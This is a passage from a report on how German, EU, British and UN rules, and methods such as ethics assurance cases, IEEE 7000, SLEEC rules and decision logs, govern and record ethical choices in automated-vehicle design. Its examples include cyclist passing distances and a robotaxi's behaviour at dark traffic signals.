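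The commission also held that genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, "cannot be clearly standardized". It reasoned that under criminal law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court judges culpability afterwards, when it knows the circumstances, whereas a programmer would have to decide beforehand and in general terms. The commission therefore wanted engineers to design cars that avoid dilemmas, and it wanted a public agency to collect the lessons of crashes.

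This is a good account of what courts do, but engineers still have a problem, because a car in a dilemma will brake, swerve or carry on whether or not anyone has standardised the choice.

The rules are also vague on contested questions. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion to guide public policy*, point out that one rule forbids offsetting victims against one another but also states that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The same rule forbids people who create a traffic risk from sacrificing those who are not involved. According to a later explanation, this means that software must not always save the driver, but must not put the driver last either. Awad and colleagues find the vagueness understandable, because committing to one side of such a trade-off is a large responsibility for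 a few experts.

### What passed into German law

The government's bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), became law later that year. It requires a system that avoids and reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority, and does not weight lives by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering someone. Its technical requirements omit the ban on offsetting victims and the protection for uninvolved people, which were harder to agree on.

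The ban on using personal characteristics constrains engineers little for now because, as Hölzer notes, current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status. The ban also does not cover unintended unequal treatment. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and a detector may miss kinds of people who are rare in its training data. A company could therefore obey the ban and still sell a car that protects children less well than adults. Hölzer wants policymakers to say how much of this inequality is acceptable.

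Under the bill, a car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must enter a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve it. For example, a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry could propose crossing a solid line. Tesla's rolling stop would not qualify, because a car can always stop at the sign and then continue. The car must not carry out any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people. An identifiable person therefore makes the decision, but the bill's list of supervisors' duties does not include a test for when breaking a rule is acceptable.

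### The EU's version

In 2022, the European Commission issued rules for certifying that a fully automated vehicle's design meets the requirements for sale, a process called type approval. The rules contain almost the same ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. They also state that the protection of people outside the vehicle must not be "subordinated" to that of people inside, so a carmaker may not sell a car that puts its own passengers first. This is clearer than anything the German commission said about passengers, but the rules do not specify how much risk passengers should take to spare a pedestrian.

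Where passengers may stand or ride without seat belts, the rules limit jerk to 5 metres per second cubed, the same figure Uber used in Tempe. But the rules allow a vehicle to exceed the limit in an emergency, which Uber's design did not.

After a crash, a car must aim to stop and then reach a minimal risk condition in "the safest possible place". Cruise's car in San Francisco stopped and then pulled over, so its engineers could have argued that the design met this requirement.

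The manufacturer also defines the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. An authority reviews the result. ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, objected that the draft's compliance tests concentrated on other vehicles and did not sufficiently cover pedestrians and cyclists in towns.

### Careful and competent drivers in Britain

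Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts from an open-ended standard. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and must make roads safer. British law already uses nearly the same phrase to define careless driving, so courts have experience applying it to people.

The Act requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles, which ministers must consider when they authorise a vehicle. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft of ten principles, published on 17 June. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects to complete the regulatory framework by late 2027, as Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) reports.

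Some of the draft principles deal with moral trade-offs. Vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", so a company could not defend a car that endangers cyclists merely by showing that it protects motorists. Vehicles should also be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people. This is compatible with the German ban on distinctions by age because the ban concerns unavoidable danger, while the British principle covers ordinary driving. Under another principle, data from human drivers should represent people who follow the traffic rules, which would be a problem for a company whose network had learned to speed from its customers.

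The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. By a rough calculation, even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 600 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, more than twice the 270 million miles in Waymo's latest analysis. Injuries are more common, so an injury target would take fewer miles to test.

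### The United Nations rules

The UN rules on automated driving exist in two versions because countries belong to two separate agreements on vehicle standards. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that delegates approved both versions on 24 June 2026. Neither vote made the rules binding immediately.

The version for members of a 1958 agreement is draft Regulation No. 185. A notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives members six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. The United States belongs instead to a 1998 agreement, which requires each country to put the rules through its own national process (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

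Autonomous vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles on the road and record safety data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft emphasises a safety case over a single performance metric. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) likewise describes less reliance on strict pass/fail tests.

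One provision, as quoted by Sidley, requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Someone has to decide what counts as causing a collision, even under a rule that seems this strict. Cruise's car did not cause the first collision in San Francisco, and whether it caused the second depends on how early it should have slowed down.

| Text | Hard rules | Open standards | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
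| German ethics code, 2017 | No distinctions by personal features; people before animals and property | "As little risk as possible" to vulnerable road users | What to do in a genuine dilemma |
| German bill, 2021 | No weighting by personal characteristics; human life first; stop and ask before breaking a traffic rule | Avoid and reduce harm | Whether to save the greater number |
| EU rules, 2022 | No weighting by personal characteristics; lives outside not ranked below lives inside | "Appropriate" distances; no "unreasonable" risk | How much risk passengers should take for others |
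| British draft principles, 2026 | Existing traffic law | "Careful and competent"; no "disproportionate" increase in risk | Choices between lives |
| UN rules, 2026 | Audits, monitoring and data recording | As safe as a competent driver; must not "cause" a collision | Numerical performance limits |

### How close to a cyclist?

Suppose an automated car is about to pass a cyclist on a town road 8 metres wide as another car comes the other way. The cyclist takes up the outer metre of the road. Both cars are 2 metres wide, and the oncoming one keeps half a metre from its kerb. That leaves 8 − 1 − 2 − 2 − 0.5 = 2.5 metres to divide between the gap to the cyclist and the gap to the oncoming car.

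Taken literally, the German ethics code would have the car wait, because that poses the least risk to the cyclist. The UN standard would have it pass as a competent driver would, but doesn't specify a distance. The EU rules require "appropriate distances" from both, but don't specify how to divide the available space.

The minimum passing distance comes from ordinary traffic law, which the German bill and the EU rules both require cars to obey. Germany's road traffic regulations require at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist in a town and at least 2 metres elsewhere. Britain's Highway Code, which the first British draft principle refers to, advises at least 1.5 metres at up to 30 mph and more at higher speeds. If the road were only 7 metres wide, leaving the cyclist 1.5 metres would use up all the spare room, and the car would have to wait.

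The wider road still leaves one metre to spare. Splitting it evenly would put the car 2 metres from the cyclist and half a metre from the oncoming car. None of the texts specifies whether that is better than leaving the full metre beside the oncoming car, so an engineer will decide, perhaps by setting a planner's risk weights.

Even the hard rule leaves the company to decide how often its cars may pass too closely, because a car cannot hold its distance perfectly. Suppose its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. If engineers aim for exactly 1.5 metres, the legal minimum set by the legislature, the car will pass too closely half the time. If they aim for 1.9 metres, it will do so about 2% of the time.

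Outsiders may find it hard to check how an automated car passes cyclists. The EU rules list intentional lane crossings among the events a car records, but require it to store them only if an event such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre follows within 30 seconds. The car therefore need not keep a record of a pass that only frightens the cyclist.

### Public rules and private judgement

Competition is one reason to set by law how much room automated cars must give cyclists. A company whose cars leave more room will have slower cars than its rivals, which puts it at a disadvantage because its customers are the people in the cars. A legal minimum removes that disadvantage. It also gives cyclists, who cannot avoid meeting automated cars, a say through their representatives.

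Open-ended legal standards leave much of this to companies, which can decide in private. To guard against that, the German commission asked for public guidance on programming, reviewed by an independent body. The EU rules require manufacturers to give the operating manual to owners and the authorities, but not to publish it. The British draft leaves out explainability, which the Department for Transport thinks other parts of the regulatory framework should handle. A cyclist could therefore know that a car met the legal standard without knowing what distance its engineers had chosen, or why.

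Legislators often know less than engineers about what a car can measure, and a number that suits one road may be wrong for another. Manufacturers may also do no more than a fixed minimum requires. These are good reasons for open-ended standards on matters such as adapting to rain, but they are weaker when the car can measure the condition and the risk falls on people outside the car.

Officials can also publish an interpretation of an open-ended standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a document that officials have been drafting to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the UN rules consistently. If the guidance is specific, officials from many countries will have debated what a word like "competent" requires before a programmer has to decide.

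### Do citizens have to decide?

Paulo and Kirchmair, whose book Hölzer reviews, want citizens to decide whom self-driving cars save, but not by vote count alone. Their method judges policies by how closely they match public preferences and how well they fit established moral theories, and it uses human rights to break ties.

Public opinion and moral theories are both divided on whether age should affect who is saved. Many people prefer to save the young, but in a study that offered equal treatment as an option, 61.1% chose it. A utilitarian might favour people with more years to live, while a Kantian would refuse to distinguish between people by age. The right to equality settles the question because it rules out using age.

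Hölzer, who works for Mercedes-Benz but wrote the review as a doctoral student, accepts that the public should have a say. Hölzer's main objection is that Paulo and Kirchmair set probabilities aside when they discuss dilemmas, yet call for regulation that "needs to talk to code", and code has to work with probabilities. Hölzer adds that human rights can rule out some policies without identifying the right one among the rest.

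Hölzer also disputes a key figure. Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of people in the same study preferred to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment, and that 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer says the study's supplementary data appear to show the reverse. If so, the book loses much of its evidence that most people want to protect the larger group, which Paulo and Kirchmair call perhaps their most important finding.

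Hölzer's alternative is to make braking the default in a crash. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping already comes close. It permits a swerve only if the swerve is at least as safe as braking, is not predicted to hit anyone, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. These conditions protect people who were not part of the original danger, and they are far more specific than anything in the German ethics code.

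A braking default is still a moral choice that citizens could debate. It also does not determine how sure a car must be before it brakes hard, or how it should divide the spare metre beside a cyclist. Paulo and Kirchmair's claim is more persuasive for these everyday questions than for the dilemmas in their book, because the answers affect people daily and do not require a car to recognise anyone's age.

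Awad and colleagues propose a way to derive rules from the public's judgments about short scenarios. People compare two actions in each scenario, and researchers score how far each action satisfies or violates duties such as preventing harm. Software then searches for the smallest differences in those scores that account for every answer. In their example, a care robot learns to call a doctor when a patient refuses medicine if the refusal would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a substantial benefit.

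The method produces a rule that both a machine and a citizen can read. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the public can be biased or poorly informed, and that a majority may put its own interests above a minority's. Cyclists are a minority in most places, so a survey about passing distances could easily favour drivers. The method also learns its rules from cases where people agree on which action is preferable, and drivers and cyclists may not agree about the spare metre.

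## Keeping the judgement on record: assurance cases, value requirements and decision logs

Where the law leaves a choice open, such as how to divide the spare metre beside a cyclist, somebody at the company will set a number. A short note beside that number in the code can preserve the reason for it. Researchers and standards bodies have developed fuller methods that also help a team question the reason and notice when it no longer holds. Waymo's confirmation check at dark traffic lights, which left cars standing in the road during the San Francisco blackout, is a good test for these methods.

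### An assurance case for ethics

UK law requires companies to make the overall risk from a system as low as reasonably practicable. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that designs meeting this standard can distribute the risk differently. For example, more sensitive object detection shifts some risk from pedestrians to drivers behind the vehicle. If two designs are equally safe overall, engineers may choose the cheaper one or decide according to whose risk they think matters more. Menon and Alexander argue that companies have had no way to record such ethical reasons, and propose an ethics assurance case to do so.

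They want engineers to describe who could be harmed by each risk, what would cause the harm, and how near and how soon it would occur, as well as the size of the risk. Their example of a distant harm is a traffic jam that delays an ambulance several streets away, which is close to what happened in San Francisco. An engineer who considered only collisions at the dark junction would have missed that delay.

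The team then states a risk profile, a policy for trading risks against each other. Menon and Alexander describe several in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (2018). The invented figures below show annual injuries before and after a safety improvement that prevents three a year.

| | Pedestrians | Drivers behind | Passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
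| Fairness in improvement | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Fairness in outcome | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

"Fairness in improvement" means reducing every risk by a similar amount. "Fairness in outcome" means reducing the largest risk first, to bring all of them to a similar level. The total risk is the same under both, so a company that published only the total would hide which approach it had chosen. Menon and Alexander cite Google's stated priority of not hitting unprotected road users as a partial example of fairness in outcome.

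Other profiles accept an increase in one risk. A "long-term risk benefit" profile accepts more harm now in return for less later, which is a common argument for introducing driverless cars early. "External risk transfer" accepts more risk from one system to reduce risk in a wider system. A car would follow this profile if it crossed a dark junction without confirmation so as not to block an ambulance. Menon and Alexander expect teams to combine profiles, and they want an explicit justification for any long-term benefit.

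The assurance case is a set of claims, each with supporting evidence. The last column of the table applies the claims to the dark-signal check.

| Claim | What the company has to show | Possible evidence for the dark-signal check |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Its developers followed a code of professional ethics | Audits of the development work |
| B1 | It has specified the car's ethics, which fit local law and expectations | Consultation with the fire department about blocked lanes |
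| C1 | The ethics survive translation into a risk profile and design requirements | A limit on waiting in a lane, linked to the profile |
| D1 | The car meets those requirements | A simulated blackout with more requests than agents can answer |
| E1 | The company finds and reduces conflicts that emerge later | Records of how long cars wait for answers |

A team fills in the template in seven phases. It first examines the developers' professional ethics, and can stop the project at that point if it has concerns. It then identifies the norms of the place where the car will drive, decides which ethics the car should follow, negotiates a risk profile and turns it into requirements. The team builds, tests and monitors the car, and finally withdraws it from use. If a test fails, the team returns to the requirements. If the car's behaviour after release conflicts with the chosen ethics, the team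 returns to the norms, because the car may have met circumstances that nobody considered. Returning to the norms suits a case like the blackout, when far more cars than usual needed answers.

Menon and Alexander do not recommend particular ethical principles, although they assume compliance with human rights law. A company could therefore build a sound case for a car that puts its passengers before pedestrians, which the EU's rules would forbid. Menon and Alexander would require the company to tell both groups about this policy so that they can give informed consent to the risks they bear, but a pedestrian who objects would still have to share the street with the cars.

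### Could anyone reasonably object?

In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) present a University of York method for judging whether the use of a system is ethically acceptable. Under this method, the use is acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The argument rests on four principles from medical ethics, all supported by transparency: justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm, and respect for human autonomy.

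The company lists the affected groups and records the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy for each. It needs evidence for the benefits because, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson puts it, "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". This requirement would make a long-term risk-benefit profile hard to defend.

The team then compares the groups. If one bears risk and gains nothing, the team must change the design or the service, or abandon the deployment. It also checks that the service does not entrench inequalities, for example by being hard for disabled people to use. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups propose adjustments until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. For a hypothetical robotaxi service, Porter and colleagues suggest that agreement might depend on publishing air-quality data and retraining local taxi drivers.

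The result can depend on how finely the team divides the groups. City residents as a whole may gain from robotaxis if the cars crash less often than human drivers. But a team that listed only "residents" would miss that someone whose ambulance is stuck behind a stalled robotaxi bears a risk and gains nothing from the ride.

The two methods fit together well. A team could use the York argument to decide whether a risk profile is acceptable, then use Menon and Alexander's template to show that the car follows it. Porter and colleagues concede that they lack settled ways to measure much of what their argument covers, including psychological harm and limits on autonomy.

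*Fair by design* (2024) describes an open-source tool for building ethics assurance cases. *E-LENS* (2025) proposes linking each case to what users require. For a robotaxi, this would favour passengers unless people outside the car also counted as users.

### IEEE 7000, from values to requirements

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, is a standard for dealing with ethical concerns during design. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how it works. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard. The dark-signal examples below are this report's additions.

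1. The team studies where people will use the system and talks to those it affects. A facilitator called a Value Lead guides the work and discourages the team from starting with a ready-made list of values. In an exercise about a shop's location-tracking system, students who had read such a list named privacy as the main issue. Students who visited the shop instead found that elderly customers cared most about getting help.
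2. Participants answer three questions based on moral theories. What good and harm would the system do at scale? How would it affect people's character in the long run? Which principles does the team want to preserve in society?
3. The team groups the answers under core values and lists the qualities that support or undermine each. For the dark-signal check, one core value might be emergency access, with a clear lane as one of its qualities. The team then adds anything the participants missed that appears in law or philosophy.
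4. Executives and representatives of the affected groups rank the core values. Legal duties can move a value up the ranking.
5. The team writes ethical value requirements, with thresholds that engineers can test where possible. An example is "No car waits in a traffic lane for an agent's answer for more than 60 seconds."
6. Engineers identify threats to each requirement and design a control for each threat. A surge in requests threatens the 60-second limit, and a timer in the car is one control. For particularly critical values, such as health, they also estimate the likelihood and damage, and document the risk that remains.
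7. The team numbers every link from value to control and keeps the chain in a Value Register. If the system does not deliver a value in use, the team reopens that chain.

Some requirements concern the organisation rather than the software. In the shop, the company has to hire enough staff to respond when customers press a help button. A robotaxi company likewise has to hire enough staff to respond when its cars need help. A register that contained only software requirements would omit these duties.

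Spiekermann and Winkler write that the standard ranks core values and does not treat them as trade-offs. But ranking emergency access above passengers' convenience does not determine whether a car should wait for 30 seconds or 60. Whoever writes the number into a requirement still has to make that trade-off, so this is the most important decision to explain in the register.

### SLEEC rules and their exceptions

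SLEEC rules express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms in a restricted language that software can check. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) credits Townsend and colleagues with introducing them. Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", often with a time limit, and may have exceptions that begin with "unless".

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care robot that must call emergency support within two minutes when the smoke alarm sounds. When the robot finds a person on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person does not agree. In that case, it must not call for four minutes.

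Each rule is reasonable, but they conflict if a person refuses help and the smoke alarm sounds within the next two minutes, because the robot must call before the ban on calling ends. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves time to report the fire. However, the robot would then respect a refusal for only a minute even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would remove the conflict without shortening the ban in other cases. The software can find a conflict and confirm that a repair removes it, but people have to decide which value to compromise.

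Checking the rules also revealed that the ban on calling without consent would apply to an unconscious person, who cannot agree to a call and most needs help. Calinescu and colleagues therefore limit the ban to responsive people. The robot then needs a new way to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person answers.

Similar rules could cover the dark-signal check:

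- When the car reaches a dark signal, then do not cross for two minutes, unless an agent confirms.
- When an emergency vehicle comes up behind, then clear the lane within 20 seconds.

If the car can clear the lane only by crossing, it cannot obey both rules unless it gets a prompt answer. A checker could detect this conflict once engineers had specified the blocked lane, and they could add an exception for emergency vehicles. But the checker would not detect that 50 cars might ask at the same time when there are only 40 agents, because the rules describe one car and don't mention the queue.

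The conditions in these rules are usually either true or false. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. That would suit a condition such as "the road ahead is clear", although someone would still have to choose how clear the road must be before the car moves.

### Indicators and release approval

A recorded reason can become outdated without anyone noticing. UL 4600, first published in 2020 as a safety standard for autonomous products, addresses this through safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false and the company must investigate.

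For the dark-signal check, the claim might be that agents answer quickly enough to keep cars from blocking traffic, and the indicator might be the share of requests that take more than a minute. The overall crash rate would be a poor substitute, because it could stay low while cars held up ambulances. Waymo's new alert for sudden rises in requests is meant for staff to act on that evening, whereas engineers use an indicator in a safety case to detect that part of their argument may be wrong.

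Waymo has published an unusual amount about how it approves software. Its test is "absence of unreasonable risk", the car industry's standard definition of safety, and "unreasonable" needs interpretation here too. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) breaks the test down by factors such as how severe the harm could be and what role the car plays in a conflict with another road user. *Safe to deploy* (Waymo, 2025) introduces twelve readiness criteria and the governance structure that guides the decision. Waymo explains in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) that no single metric can establish safety. The criteria therefore cover whether the system meets its requirements, performs well where it will drive, reduces known risks and has monitoring to catch new ones.

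Waymo published the criteria in June 2025 and, two months later, released the software that made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses. Approval had not caught the fault, so Waymo had to rely heavily on monitoring to find it. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes using on-road results to check the metrics behind an approval, and acting quickly when safety problems emerge. In Austin, more than five weeks passed between the first known violation and Waymo's decision to send out an early fix. A threshold set in advance, such as a single confirmed pass of a stopped school bus, would have given the company a reason to reopen the approval much sooner.

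### An illustrative record for the dark-signal check

A team can combine the main ideas from these methods on one page. The record below illustrates this for an imaginary company. Its figures were either invented for it or taken from the earlier queue example, and none are Waymo's.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | At a dark signal, an unsure car asks an agent and waits up to 60 seconds. Without an answer, it treats the junction as a four-way stop if it puts the risk of crossing below 1%. Otherwise, it turns away and parks clear of traffic. If an emergency vehicle approaches, the car stops waiting and makes way as soon as it safely can. |
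| Values in tension | Safety at the junction, emergency access, and mobility for passengers and other traffic |
| Who bears the risk | If the car crosses too soon: people at the junction and its passengers. If it waits too long: drivers behind it and anyone who needs an ambulance or fire engine. If it turns away: passengers, who arrive late. |
| Reason for 60 seconds | Asking stops being worthwhile after about 90 seconds. The team left a margin because it does not trust its estimate of how many cars a stopped car holds up. |
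| Assumptions | Twenty agents each take 30 seconds per answer, so they can handle 40 requests a minute. A car in a blacked-out area asks once every 10 minutes. The agents can therefore support 400 such cars at once. |
| Evidence | A simulated outage with 200 cars. The team has not tested a larger one. |
| Dissent | An operations manager wanted 30 seconds, because a queue behind the car can trap a fire engine. A safety engineer wanted no limit, because an agent may see a pedestrian whom the software has missed. |
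| Missing voices | The team has not yet asked the fire department. |
| Owner | The director of fleet operations, who can change the limit, add agents and suspend the service |
| Reopen the decision if | More than 5% of requests in any 10 minutes go unanswered for 60 seconds; a car blocks an emergency vehicle; a car crashes after crossing without an answer; or the city's fleet grows by 25%. |

The figure of 90 seconds comes from the same formula as the queue example, in which a prompt answer costs 1 and asking stops being worthwhile once its cost, c, exceeds about 9.9. If each waiting car holds up five others, a minute's wait costs 6, so after w minutes

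c = 1 + 6w.

This reaches 9.9 when w is about 1.5 minutes. The same formula gives the 1% limit for crossing without an answer. An engineer who thinks a stopped car holds up ten others can redo the calculation and get about 49 seconds, which supports the operations manager's view.

The assumptions are just as useful, because someone planning for a citywide blackout could use them to calculate in advance whether agents would keep up. With 500 cars in the blacked-out area, agents would receive 50 requests a minute and could answer only 40. About 20% of requests would go unanswered, four times the level that reopens the decision. San Francisco's blackout involved 829 cars, though not necessarily all at once.

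The dissent should also stay in the record after the team decides. If a car later hits a pedestrian at a dark junction after its minute is up, investigators can use the safety engineer's objection to work out where to look. The emergency-vehicle rule partly addresses the operations manager's concern, but a car can make way only if it has room to move.

A record like this is much easier to write after a blackout than before one. Waymo introduced its check during early deployment, when a team might not have listed request volume as an assumption, in which case no indicator would have measured it. The record therefore includes fleet growth as a trigger, so that a review happens even if nobody has foreseen which assumption will fail.

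### Do these methods change designs?

The most detailed evidence concerns SLEEC rules. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) describes nine projects in which engineers worked with people such as a lawyer, an ethicist and a psychologist. They wrote 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The checking software then found 20 conflicts and 38 gaps that would let a system follow every rule and still do something the team considered harmful.

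Twelve of the conflicts came from two driving projects, one of which was about recognising emergency vehicles and giving them priority. That team began with 19 rules and, after the check, added 20, refined four and deleted one, so a careful manual review had missed a lot.

The study had no control group, and its co-authors wrote the rules, although a separate group of them developed the checking method. The changes were to written rules rather than to cars on the road. The counts are also uncertain, because *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) mentions 233 rules too but reports only 40 problems in total. Four practitioners in that paper compared two versions of the software, and all four resolved problems faster with the newer one. That makes the tool more convenient, but it doesn't show that the resulting rules are better.

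Spiekermann and Winkler cite several case studies of IEEE 7000. Innovation students who examined a Viennese telemedicine start-up listed 54 ways its platform could violate people's values and 63 ways it could promote them. Across three cases, the method uncovered about ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that the method would change 80% to 85% of how one designs a system and was willing to use it again. These results are encouraging, but they come from people who helped develop the standard. A longer list of harms also does not guarantee a better product, and none of the cases involved a vehicle.

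There is less evidence for ethics assurance cases. Menon and Alexander leave a case study to future work, and Porter and colleagues use an imaginary robotaxi service as their example. Porter and colleagues would count the method a success if teams could complete the argument, find problems that other methods miss, and make concrete changes that distribute the effects more fairly.

None of these studies measures whether the people at risk ended up safer. A small trial could at least test whether records preserve the reasons for design decisions. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same unfamiliar code, with decision records for only one group, and ask both to change a constant. They could then count how many engineers in each group identified the people the change would affect.

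### Paperwork, lawsuits and excuses

Safety cases can become a paper exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the work as box-ticking. An ethics case is at least as vulnerable to this, because writing a sentence about respect for human dignity is easier than finding evidence of a fire hazard.

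Porter and colleagues warn against using their argument as a checklist, but a warning will not prevent that. It would help more to keep records short, limit them to choices that shift risk between people, and attach each one to an indicator, so that someone has to respond when the indicator crosses its threshold.

Companies also have reason to fear that records will create legal exposure. An injured person's lawyer could use a document showing that managers knowingly accepted more risk to pedestrians. Tesla's written description of rolling stops, for example, gave regulators a specific design choice to object to. Lawyers may therefore advise engineers to write as little as possible, or to use uninformative phrases such as "risk acceptable".

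Keeping no record gives a company limited protection, however. Uber's rule on emergency braking became public anyway, through its engineers' email and the federal investigation. A careful record might help a company show that it had considered the danger and listened to objections, though courts in different countries may treat such records differently. Legislators could protect honest records from some uses in court, as some countries do for voluntary safety reports in aviation. This protection should not let companies keep the choice itself secret, or the public could not learn whose risk they had accepted.

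The hardest objection to answer is that companies use records to justify choices they have already made. An assurance case is an argument for a conclusion, so its writers naturally look for supporting evidence. Spiekermann and Winkler report that when a telemedicine company applied their method after settling on its business purpose, its managers were less willing to change course. Managers at a robotaxi company that has announced a launch date may be similarly reluctant.

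Teams can make this harder by dating the record before testing begins, including the options they rejected, and asking someone outside the project to argue against the decision. The process must also allow for refusal. Calinescu and colleagues count cancelling a project as a positive outcome if the team cannot meet its ethical requirements, and Menon and Alexander's process allows for a stop in its first phase. An auditor could check how often a company changed or dropped a proposal because of what it recorded. If a hundred records in a row show that the first number suggested was approved, the company was probably writing them afterwards.
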